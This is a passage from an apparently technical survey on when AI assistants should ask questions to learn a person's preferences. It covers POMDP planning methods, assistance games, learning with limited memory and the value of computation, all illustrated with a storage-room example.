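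The VOI rule accounts for only part of this success. These figures come from the best version of REVOIR, which tracks the probability of each of 16 preferences separately. A version with the same VOI rule but six complete profiles as its particles scored only 33 to 36% without examples, no better than ReAct. Splitting the posterior into separate preferences therefore made a large difference, probably because six complete profiles leave out most of the possible combinations. Examples of real profiles raised the six-profile version's scores to between 48 and 50%.

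REVOIR also stopped early when each question reduced the score by the equivalent of only 0.05 percentage points. The agent asked about two questions, although an assistant that was told every preference scored about 7 to 10 points more. The agent may have been overconfident, or it may have missed questions that were valuable only in combination. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't include a version that looked further ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their one-step estimate as "tractable but myopic", and name efficient multi-step estimates and trials with real users as the next steps.

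## Planning several questions ahead

One-step VOI assigns no value to a question whose answer matters only in combination with a later one. An agent can account for some of the value such questions have by planning further ahead, as long as it doesn't try to work through every possible conversation.

Planners start from the Bellman equation, which extends the earlier formula for planning a conversation to actions of every kind. As in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026), let V_d(b) be the most reward the agent can expect from belief b with d steps left. Then

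V_d(b) = maxₐ [ Σ_U b(U) × r_U(a) + γ × Σₑ P(e | b, a) × V_{d−1}(bₑ) ]

Here r_U(a) is the immediate reward for action a under candidate U, e is what the agent observes next, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A question is an action whose immediate reward is the negative of its cost under every candidate. Other actions can both earn reward and provide information, as when the agent moves a box and the owner objects. If actions change the visible world, V also depends on that world's state.

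In the storage room, suppose the owner and her sister each answer correctly 80% of the time, the agent can ask each of them once, and each question subtracts 0.1 from a plan's value. The table lists the five plans worth considering, with each plan's value under the two candidates after these deductions and the range of beliefs for which it is best.

| Plan | Owner does not want the papers | Owner wants them | Best when the probability that she wants them is |
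|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 10 | −40 | below 0.012 |
| Ask the owner, then her sister if the owner says "keep them"; store only if both say so | 9.64 | −10.74 | 0.012 to 0.112 |
| Ask the owner and do as she says | 8.70 | −3.30 | 0.112 to 0.124 |
| Ask the owner, then her sister if the owner says "throw them out"; discard only if both say so | 7.66 | 4.04 | 0.124 to 0.651 |
| Store | 4 | 6 | above 0.651 |

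As with single acts, the value of each plan is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and V at any probability is the height of the highest line. At a probability of 0.02, the plan in the second row is worth 9.23, compared with 9 for discarding at once.

A one-step agent that recalculates after every answer does as well as the full planner between about 0.034 and 0.336. It does worse only outside that range, where no single question is worth asking but two together might be. At 0.02 it loses 0.23 by discarding the box immediately, and at 0.5 it loses 0.85 by storing it immediately.

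The table is short because there are only two people to ask. With 20 yes/no questions and 50 possible acts, an agent that can ask one question has about 50,000 plans to choose from, and an agent that can ask two has about 50 billion.

### Planning for a few beliefs

Most of those plans are best only for beliefs the agent will never hold. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes point-based value iteration, which plans only for a selected set of beliefs. The planner works backwards from the last step. For each selected belief, it tries every action, works out the posterior after each possible observation, and finds the plan already saved for the following step that is best for that posterior. It then saves the best combination of action and follow-up plans. With 100 selected beliefs, it keeps at most 100 plans for each step.

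The planner chooses the beliefs by starting from the agent's current belief, simulating what could happen next, and adding some of the beliefs it reaches. It can stop at any time and use the plans it has, or continue improving them.

With 100 beliefs, 20 yes/no questions and 1,000 candidate utility functions, each backward step takes about 400 million multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, planning ten questions ahead takes about four seconds, while the exact calculation would take days even after merging equivalent conversations.

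The planner neglects beliefs far from the stored ones. Suppose it has saved only the plan for 0.02, and then the owner mentions that she has been looking for some old letters, which raises the probability to 0.5. The saved plan is now worth −0.55, while the best plan is worth 5.85. Dhruv Malik and colleagues, who adapted the method to assistance games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the error is at most

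(R_max − R_min) × ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. This guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards spanning 50 units, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows an error of 2,000, although no two plans can differ by more than 1,000.

Later versions use computation more selectively. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) updates only a random subset of the stored beliefs at each stage, because one new plan often improves the value estimates for many beliefs at once. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) uses both an upper and a lower bound on the value. The gap between the bounds shows how much better the best plan could be than the current one.

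### Simulating conversations

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need to choose beliefs in advance. The planner draws a utility function from the posterior, simulates a conversation with an owner who has that utility function, and records how well it ends. It stores a tree of possible histories, with the number of visits to each branch and the average result. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action a with the highest

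average result of a + C × √(ln N / n(a))

where N is the number of visits to that point, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and C controls how much it explores. The second term sends the search back to actions it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, the planner finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as choosing at random.

The simulated agent must choose using these averages, which pool all the utility functions that could have led to the same conversation. If it could choose using the utility function the planner had just drawn, it would never need to ask anything. Because it can't, a question's value comes from the better choices that follow it.

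The search neglects branches it rarely visits, which is a problem when an unlikely candidate has high stakes. If the probability that the owner wants the papers is 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 simulations includes an owner who wants them, and then the planner finds no benefit in asking. Even if some do, discarding the papers yields either 10 or −40, so the planner needs about 4,900 simulations to estimate its value with a standard error of 0.1. It needs a precise estimate because the advantage of asking is only 0.23.

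### Shortcuts that put no value on learning

Some cheaper methods keep a posterior over utility functions and still give the agent no reason to pay for information. One is QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the true utility function after its next step. It scores each action by

Q(b, a) = Σ_U b(U) × Q_U(a)

where Q_U(a) is the value of taking a now and then acting perfectly for U. The agent solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate and averages the results.

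In a variant of the original case, the agent can also leave the box for a day at a cost of 0.1. The probability is still 0.1, and asking the owner still costs 1. QMDP values asking at 9.6 − 1 = 8.6 and waiting at 9.6 − 0.1 = 9.5, because it assumes the agent will learn the answer either way. Discarding the box is worth only 5, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed the next day, so it waits again. It keeps losing 0.1 a day and never asks the question, which would have raised its expected utility to 6.6. If the agent couldn't wait, it would ask something, but it would rate a question about the weather as highly as one about the papers.

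In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) call this approximation optimistic and rarely accurate for typical POMDPs, but identify assistance games in which it is exact. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot does.

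Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the person is building as if alone. A block at the side fits both shapes, so it raises the probability only to 1/3, however rational the robot thinks she is. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. A robot that expects her to choose a helpful signal instead concludes from the side block that she wants the first shape, because she would have put her block on top to avoid confusion if she had wanted the second.

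The person loses nothing by sending either signal, and each signal identifies a single goal, so the robot knows the goal after one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that under these conditions, in the limit of perfectly rational players, QMDP's assumption gives an optimal strategy, which the robot can compute about as quickly as if it already knew the goal. The agent in the storage room doesn't meet these conditions, since it has to give something up for an answer that may be wrong.

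Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is simpler still. The agent draws one utility function from its posterior and acts as if that one were certainly true. With the original numbers, it discards the papers 90% of the time and stores them 10% of the time, for an expected utility of 4.92. It never asks first, because asking would lower its expected result from 10 to 9 if it has drawn "doesn't want them", and from 6 to 5 if it has drawn "wants them".

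An agent that faces many similar boxes and always sees the owner's reaction can still do well this way. Its random draws lead it to try different acts, and it learns from the results. But it doesn't choose acts in order to learn, so it stops learning if it has to give something up to find out how the owner reacted.

### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a 2016 workshop, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it accepts a fixed penalty. They begin with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards.

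The best strategy is to gather information for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't gather information at one step, it reaches the next with the same information and less time to use it, so gathering more can only have become less valuable. Deciding when to stop is difficult. If each option either succeeds or fails, the exact calculation involves on the order of n²ᴷ situations, where n is the number of steps and K is the number of options. With six options and 10,000 steps, that is about 10⁴⁸ situations.

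One-step VOI usually stops too soon, because observing a single reward seldom changes which option seems best. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. The agent observes the reward only if the total cost of those observations is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from settling on its current favourite. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the alternatives at any one cost per observation, but it was more reliable across different costs.

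In problems where actions also move the agent from one state to another, VOI can be estimated separately for the reward in each state. Greedy VOI compares the current agent with one that also knows that reward. Omniscient VOI compares an agent that knows every other reward with one that knows them all. The two measures can disagree completely. In the earlier example of two boxes with possibly swapped labels, reading a label has a greedy VOI of zero but a high omniscient VOI. With two witnesses who always agree, hearing one has a high greedy VOI but an omniscient VOI of zero, because the second adds nothing once the agent has heard the first.

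The agent then multiplies the VOI of each reward per episode by the number of episodes remaining, divides by the penalty for each look, and looks at the reward that many times. For example, if knowing a reward is worth 0.05 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain and each look carries a penalty of 10, the agent looks five times.

Krueger and colleagues tested these rules over 4,096 episodes in small artificial worlds. The VOI agents did best in a corridor that forked at the end, because they ignored rewards in states every route passed through. In a simple chain of ten states, they earned more reward than agents that used simulation to choose a single number of looks for every state, but they looked so often that they did worse overall once each look was deducted. Krueger and colleagues discuss the greedy and omniscient estimates together and don't say which did better. They also warn that the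 experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

### Removing the human's decision rules

In an assistance game, the coordinator also has to choose among exponentially many rules for the human. Malik and colleagues remove this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows her own objective.

Their planner also works backwards, so when it reaches a given step, it already has the robot's planned response to each thing the human might do. It can therefore calculate how good each action would be for a human with any given objective θ. It assumes she takes the best one, so it ignores the rest. This leaves only the robot's actions to search over, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

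In a simulated kitchen with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six in 0.31 seconds. The change used in the new method also improves point-based methods and tree search.

The method no longer requires a perfectly rational human. It works with any known rule that gives the probability of each of her actions based on how good it is, such as the noisily rational model. But she must judge those actions by how the robot will respond, so the planner assumes she can predict its behaviour. In one solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because preparing any ingredient might mislead the robot.

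Real people may not signal this way. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human followed the cooperative strategy. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

The kitchen had at most a handful of possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person and an assistant build a house together in a world based on the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the design. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the design and loses 1 point if it takes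 the building further from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human in advance, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They train a neural network that reads the history so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of choosing each assistant action;
- an estimate of future reward;
- the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house;
- the probability of each human action.

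The predictions about the house serve as the utility posterior. They consist of 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location, so they don't capture how blocks depend on one another. This has little effect when the assistant scores a single move, because the reward is a sum over blocks.

During the search, the planner picks an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's predictions and calculates the expected reward. It then adds both actions to the history and runs the network again to get new predictions about the house. This lets the assistant plan around what it might learn from the person's next action. After each batch of games, training moves the network's choices towards the search's choices and corrects its predictions using what happened in the games.

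Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use a model of the world. They also trained two imitators. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a human builder would do next. The other had the same training and then learned to copy an expert assistant. The table shows results with simulated humans on new houses. The table's two groups of rows use different human models, so rows are comparable only within a group.

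| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Part built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| | PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| | AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| Imitation plus planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
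| | Imitates a builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| | Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO probably failed because its reward signal was too noisy. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The comparison with imitation is less fair, because the imitator had only nine games from the expert to copy, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps.

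In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

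These results show that an assistant can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about a goal, but they provide little evidence about when to ask, because this assistant can't ask questions. It learns only by watching and being corrected. Turning off the search after training also made no difference to its performance. The search had helped to train a good policy, and the trained network could choose well without it.

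### Planning conversations

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that existing solvers for POMDPs and assistance games can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language, so their assistant looks only one question ahead. *MIGU* (2026), a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions about objects, also looks only one step ahead, so that it can respond quickly. To save more time, it keeps only the most probable interpretations whose combined probability reaches 90%. With the original storage-room numbers, that rule would remove the possibility that the owner wants the papers, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

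*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) searches further ahead, using a tree in which each node is a belief and each branch is something the agent could say. A simple stand-in for the user supplies the replies, so a longer search needs no extra calls to a language model. The search tries informative questions first and gives them a bonus for expected information gain, on top of the reward for completing the task. The bonus may help when the search is too short to reach the decisions a question would improve. But a correct multi-step calculation already counts those improvements, so a large bonus could make the agent ask questions whose answers would never change what it does.

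It is unclear whether planning several questions ahead does noticeably better in short conversations than choosing the most informative question each time. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), which covers learning a new user's preferences from a few questions, leaves this open. It proposes tree search as a next step, since its belief updates need little enough computation to make the search practical.

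## Learning values with limited memory

A plan to ask several questions works only if the agent still has the earlier answers when it chooses its next step. An agent with little memory may have lost them or kept only a rough summary. This affects how well it can learn what someone wants and which questions are worth asking.

### What an exact learner has to store

An agent that stores every answer needs more memory with each one, but often a count is enough. Suppose the agent asks many people whether its owner wants to keep some papers, and each person is independently right 80% of the time. Every "keep them" multiplies the odds that the owner wants the papers by 4, and every "throw them out" divides the odds by 4. After 1,000 answers, the agent can replace 1,000 bits of history with the difference between the two counts, which takes only 11 bits. This difference is a sufficient statistic,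 meaning that it gives the same posterior as the full history.

This summary is short because there are only two candidates and one kind of evidence. If the candidate utility functions can be anything, an observation may change the probability of each by a different factor. The agent may then need to store the whole utility posterior, with one number per candidate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that a robot with unrestricted beliefs and utilities about just 50 independent propositions would need to store more than 2 quadrillion numbers.

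An agent that needs little evidence can manage with little memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) point out in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that it can store the raw observations until it has enough for the accuracy it wants. If 30 yes/no answers are enough, it needs only 30 bits to store them.

### Rounding and forgetting

Suppose the agent stores its belief to the nearest 0.05. A 0.02 probability that the owner wants the papers is stored as zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. If the stored belief starts at 0.1, two answers of "throw them out" lower it to 0.05 and then to zero. If the owner does want the papers, the first two answers are both wrong 4% of the time. An exact learner would recover after three answers of "keep them", but the rounding agent's belief would stay at zero no matter how many it received.

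Rounding also erases weak evidence. If each answer is right only 52% of the time, one "keep them" answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.107, which the agent rounds back to 0.1. It can hear any number of these answers without learning anything. If the owner wants the papers, about 520 of 1,000 answers would typically be "keep them", enough to raise the probability to 0.73 if the agent didn't round.

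The agent could round at random, storing 0.02 as 0.05 with 40% probability and as zero otherwise. The stored belief is then right on average, but the agent still loses the candidate 60% of the time. Storing the odds in steps of a factor of 4 works better here, because each 80% answer then moves the belief by exactly one step and never to zero.

An agent that forgets answers may have no reason to ask for them. In the earlier case with a starting probability of 0.02, the agent should store the box only if both the owner and her sister say "keep them". If it forgets the owner's answer before it hears the sister's, it can reach a probability of only 0.075, so it discards the box whatever it hears. One bit of memory, recording whether it has already heard one "keep them", is enough to carry out the plan and gain the full 0.35 before costs.

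### What information is worth to a forgetful agent

Let s be what the agent's memory contains when it acts, and bₛ the posterior given only that. The VOI of an observation is then

Σₛ P(s) × V(bₛ) − V(b)

Several answers may leave the memory in the same state, and bₛ is then an average of the posteriors those answers would have produced. Because V is convex, this averaging can lower the VOI but not raise it. The VOI still can't fall below zero, by the same argument that proves Good's theorem, provided the agent knows how its memory behaves.

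In the original storage room, with a probability of 0.1, an 80% reliable answer has a VOI of 2.6. If the agent records the opposite of what it heard 10% of the time, the stored answer is right 74% of the time and the VOI falls to 2.0. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, it is no longer worthwhile once the agent reverses the answer more than about 27% of the time.

Information can do harm when the agent doesn't allow for errors in its records. If it records the wrong answer 45% of the time but trusts its records, following them is worth 4.9, less than the 5 it would get by discarding the box without asking.

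Planning makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent starts at 0.02, each question lowers its utility by 0.1, and it forgets every answer before it can ask the next question but plans as if it will remember. It asks the owner, hears "keep them" and decides to ask the sister. By then it has forgotten the answer, so it starts its plan again and asks the owner. It stops asking and discards the box only when the owner says "throw them out". If the owner's errors are independent each time, the agent always ends up discarding the papers, after 1.3 questions on average. Its expected utility is 8.87, less than the 9 it would get by never asking.

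A new answer may also overwrite a better one. Suppose the agent has a single bit of memory, which holds an answer from its owner, who is right 80% of the time. A neighbour who is right 60% of the time then offers an opinion. If the agent always records the latest answer, this free opinion lowers its expected utility from 7.6 to 5.6. An agent with a small memory therefore needs to be able to choose not to record evidence.

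### The best possible use of a few memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent with a given amount of memory and an endless supply of evidence can decide which of two hypotheses is true. The agent's memory is always in one of m states, and after each observation it moves to a state that depends only on the current state and that observation. The rule for choosing the next state can involve chance but must stay the same over time.

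Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. The lowest long-run probability of error is

P* = [2 × √(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / [γ^(m−1) − 1]

as long as γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller. With less memory than that, the evidence can't overturn the prior. For answers that are right 80% of the time, the two extreme likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/4, so γ = 16. With equal priors, the formula then simplifies to

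P* = 1 / (1 + 4^(m−1))

The table also gives the corresponding expected utility in the storage room at a prior of 0.1. The formula produces this value only if each prior is weighted by its stakes, 0.9 × 6 and 0.1 × 46.

| Memory states | Lowest error with equal priors | Highest expected utility in the storage room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 7.61 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 9.01 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 9.45 |
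| 5 | 0.4% | 9.56 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.60 |

An agent with two memory states does barely better with unlimited free answers than with a single answer, which gives 7.60, because it can do little except remember the last answer it heard. With a few more states, it gets most of the value of perfect information.

The limit follows from how the agent moves between its memory states. Let λᵢ be the long-run share of time it spends in state i if the owner wants the papers, divided by the share if she doesn't, and number the states so that λᵢ increases with i. In the long run, the agent must cross the boundary between states i and i + 1 upwards as often as downwards, whichever hypothesis is true.

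Any given answer is between a quarter and 4 times as likely if she wants the papers as if she doesn't. So if she wants them, the upward traffic is at most 4λᵢ times as heavy as if she doesn't, and the downward traffic is at least λᵢ₊₁/4 times as heavy. Upward and downward traffic are equal in each case, so λᵢ₊₁ is at most 16λᵢ. Across all m states, λ can grow by a factor of at most 16^(m−1).

Let α be the probability of error if she wants the papers and β the probability if she doesn't. The limit on λ implies

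αβ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β) / 16^(m−1)

When the two error rates are equal, taking square roots gives the formula for P*.

To get close to this limit, the agent can use a counter with a top and a bottom. With three states, it moves up after "keep them" and down after "throw them out", and stays put when it can't go any further. With equal priors, this counter is wrong about 14% of the time because it spends too much time in the middle. Hellman and Cover improve it by making the end states hard to leave. If the agent leaves an end state only one time in a hundred when it hears contrary evidence, its error falls to 6.0%. If it leaves even less often, the error gets closer to 5.9%. But if it never leaves, the first answer fixes its conclusion and the error is 20%.

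This accuracy is slow to achieve. An agent at the wrong end needs about 158 more answers, on average, to reach the right end. The theorem therefore suits an agent that learns by watching someone for months better than one that has to interrupt her with questions.

### Chance and clocks

The limit depends on what counts as memory. Berg and colleagues describe how an agent with a free external clock can test two hypotheses with only three states and make its error as small as it likes. An early four-state version by Thomas Cover looks for unbroken runs of one kind of answer. A long run of "keep them" is rare either way, but far rarer if the owner doesn't want the papers. The agent uses the clock to demand longer and longer runs, so mistaken changes of mind eventually stop. Keeping track of the time internally would take more and more memory, which is why Hellman and Cover require a rule that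 never changes.

Randomness can also replace memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any number of memory states, there are problems where every deterministic rule with that many states does barely better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, no matter how large the memory is, so randomness matters most when memory is very small.

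A person's preferences may also change while the agent is learning them, and an agent that rarely leaves its end states would be slow to notice. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, find that when the hidden state changes over time, the best symmetric rule may be deterministic.

### Biases that come from good design

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a decision-maker who receives signals one at a time and has to act at an unpredictable moment. If that moment is likely to be far off, the best rule is much like Hellman and Cover's. The decision-maker starts in the middle, moves one memory state at a time, and ignores nearly every signal once it reaches either end. With equal priors, the two rules also have the same limiting error rate.

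An observer might take this behaviour for prejudice. The decision-maker is overconfident after little evidence and underconfident after a lot. Suppose there are three states, 80% reliable signals and equal priors. One signal takes the decision-maker to an end state, where its belief is 94%, although the signal supports only 80%. Its belief is 94% because it has to hold the same belief every time it is in that state, and 94% is correct in the long run. After ten more signals for one hypothesis than for the other, it still believes only 94%, while an exact learner would put the chance of being wrong at about one in a million.

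The order of the evidence also matters. In the short run, early signals get too much weight because they determine which end the decision-maker reaches first. Over very long periods this effect fades, and the latest signals get too much weight instead.

The same evidence can push two people further apart. Wilson discusses a 1979 experiment in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime, and nearly all became more convinced of their original view. In Wilson's model, two people each have five memory states, with state 5 the most favourable to deterrence. An opponent starts in state 2 and a supporter in state 4, and both read four reports: against, for, for, against. The first report takes the opponent to state 1, where he almost certainly stays. The supporter drops to state 3, climbs to state 5 after the next two reports and almost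 certainly ignores the last one. Both use the best long-run rule for their memory, yet they end up more certain of their original views after balanced evidence.

When signals differ in strength, the best rule uses only the strongest signal for each hypothesis. This makes the end states as informative as possible, because only the strongest evidence leads to them. A moderately informative question can therefore have no value for a value learner with limited memory, even though an exact learner would benefit from the answer. Wilson notes that this holds only when the decision is likely to be far away. An agent that may have to act soon should use weaker signals too.

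Other models lead to similar behaviour. In the model of Jehiel and Steiner (2021), an agent can receive as many signals as it likes but can remember only a few. It benefits from choosing which ones to keep, but this selection leads it to show confirmation bias and give rare events too much weight. In *Learning with Limited Memory*, Chatterjee and Hu (2021) study which simplifications help when exact Bayesian analysis doesn't fit in memory, one of which is ignoring some information.

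### When too little memory makes learning hopeless

With two hypotheses, a little more memory greatly reduces the error. Other problems have a memory threshold below which learning takes an impractical amount of evidence. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves this for parity learning, where the learner must work out the values of n yes/no features. Each observation covers a random subset of the features and reveals only whether the number of "yes" features in it is odd or even.

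With enough memory this is easy, because the agent can save roughly n observations, each about n bits long, and solve them as a system of equations. With 1,000 features, that takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The answer itself is only 1,000 bits long, but Raz proves that any method with less than n²/25 bits of memory, here 40,000, needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with n. By the figures in Berg and colleagues' survey, that means at least 2⁴⁰ observations, or about a trillion.

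Learning with a small memory is hard because the agent has to store its partial knowledge, which can take far more space than the final answer. After some observations, the agent knows a set of equations that the features satisfy, and there are about 2^(n²) such sets, up to a constant in the exponent. Raz first shows that any method with a small memory behaves almost like one whose memory states each stand for a set of equations. To reach a state that narrows the answer down substantially, such a method must receive many observations that fit that state's equations. Each such observation is exponentially unlikely, so the chance of reaching any particular informative state is tiny, and a small memory has too few states to make up for this.

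Nobody expresses preferences as parities, so the result shows what can happen but doesn't predict how household robots will fare. If every answer concerns a single feature, the agent can keep a separate count for each feature and needs little memory. The risk arises when evidence mixes many features, such as a choice between two boxes that each hold dozens of different items. Berg and colleagues also cite later work showing that the threshold exists for a broad class of learning problems. It can persist even when only a few features matter, as one might hope is the case for human preferences.

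### Controllers and windows

Instead of having an agent with a small memory track a posterior, a designer can choose its memory states directly. These states are the nodes of a finite-state controller, and each node has an action and a rule for choosing the next node after each observation. The plan for two answers needs one node each for asking the owner, asking her sister, discarding, and storing. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, studied an early version, in which the memory state determines which of two experiments the agent performs next.

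A controller takes very little computation to run but is hard to design. Even with four nodes, four actions and two possible answers, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, ways to fill in the actions and rules. *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning In A Simple POMDP* notes that training a controller gradually from a random start can also give poor results. The paper compares controllers that can move freely between their states with a simpler design that keeps only the agent's most recent actions and rewards.

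A window of recent answers is easier to build but uses memory badly. If answers are 80% reliable and priors are equal, an agent that stores the last three answers in three bits and follows the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Three bits also give eight memory states, and if the agent can move freely between them, Hellman and Cover's formula allows an error of only 0.006%. However, an agent that uses a window adapts to a change in the owner's wishes within a few answers.

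### Compressed beliefs and coarser goals

An agent can instead keep a compressed posterior, such as a Gaussian. Any such summary discards information, so the designer has to decide which distinctions the agent can do without.

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, makes this choice precise. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods in which an agent deliberately learns a simplified version of its environment, including its reward function. Among the simplified versions whose expected distortion is at most D, the agent picks the one that requires the fewest bits of information about the true environment. That number of bits is the rate, R(D).

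The owner who might be tidy, sentimental or a historian gives a simple example. Finding out which of the three she is takes 1.49 bits on average and allows an expected utility of 10. An agent that learns only whether she is tidy needs 1 bit, and it puts the papers in the attic if she isn't. Its expected utility is 8.8, so it gives up 1.2 to save about half a bit.

In one of the methods that Arumugam and colleagues review, distortion is the square of the largest error in the value of any action. The agent uses posterior sampling, but draws a simplified environment instead of a full one. Its total expected loss over K episodes of H steps, compared with the best policy for the true environment, is at most

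√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2K(H + 1) × √D

where Γ is a finite constant. The first term limits the loss while the agent learns, and it shrinks if the target is coarser. The second limits the permanent loss from aiming at a simplified target. With four times as many episodes, the first term only doubles, while the second quadruples. A coarse target therefore suits an assistant that will help someone for an afternoon better than one that will work for her for years.

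This approach reduces the information the agent has to gather, but not necessarily the memory it needs. The agent starts from its posterior over the full environment to choose its target. If that posterior is too big to store, the agent needs a further approximation before it can use the method.

### Notes outside the agent

An agent can also record every question and answer in a file, which takes up almost no storage, and recompute its posterior from the file whenever it needs to. Memory then limits the agent less than the time it takes to find and reread the right notes.

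If the agent's notes record only "the owner doesn't want the papers", it has no earlier evidence to combine with the next "keep them", just as if it had rounded its belief to zero. If the notes leave out an answer's source, the agent may make the opposite error and count two records of one answer as independent evidence. It is safer to save the original answer, with who gave it and when, than the agent's conclusion, and the date also serves as an external clock.

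The conversation in a language model's prompt is a record of this kind, though models don't always use it correctly. When Li and colleagues' word-guessing model lost the secret word from its list, it could have recovered the word after a failed guess by rebuilding the list from the earlier answers.

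## Deciding how much to compute

An agent with a complete record of the owner's answers can still run short of time. Calculating the VOI of a question takes effort, which may outweigh anything the agent could gain from asking it.

Suppose the agent has many boxes to clear. For half of them, the probability that the owner wants the contents is 0.1, and asking her gains 1.6 after subtracting the cost of 1. For the other half, the probability is 0.001, so no single answer could change the decision and asking only loses 1. The agent can't tell which kind a box is until it does the calculation.

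| Policy | Gain when the probability is 0.1 | Gain when it is 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate VOI and ask only if it exceeds the cost | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8, minus the cost of calculating |
| Always ask | 1.6 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always asking loses 0.5 per box compared with exact VOI, and never asking loses 0.8. Calculating VOI exactly is therefore worthwhile only if the calculation itself loses less than 0.5 per box. If it loses more, the agent should ask every time.

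The answer depends on the mix of boxes. If nine in ten were of the first kind, always asking would lose only 0.1 per box. The calculation is worth the most when 38% of the boxes are of the first kind, because always asking and never asking then do equally well. Its value at that point is about 0.62.

A rough calculation may also beat an exact one. Suppose a quick check costs 0.05 and sorts the boxes correctly 90% of the time. The agent then gains 0.62 per box on average, so the exact calculation is better only if it costs less than 0.18.

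### A computation as an observation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory of such choices in 1991. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. If a computation c could produce various results r, and bᵣ is what the agent would believe after each, then

Value of computation = Σᵣ P(r) × V(bᵣ) − V(b) − cost(c)

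This is the net VOI formula, with the result of a computation replacing the owner's answer. The agent treats the computation as an observation of what it would conclude if it thought longer. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, compares the computation to a question the agent asks itself.

Suppose the agent rates discarding a box at 5, based only on a quick simulation, and storing it at 4.2. A longer simulation would change the first figure to 7 or 3, with equal probability. If the figure fell to 3, the agent would store the box, so running the longer simulation would raise the expected value of the decision from 5 to 5.6. The simulation is therefore worth 0.6 minus the value of the computing time it uses. If it could only change the figure to 5.5 or 4.5, the agent would discard the box either way and the extra computation would be wasted.

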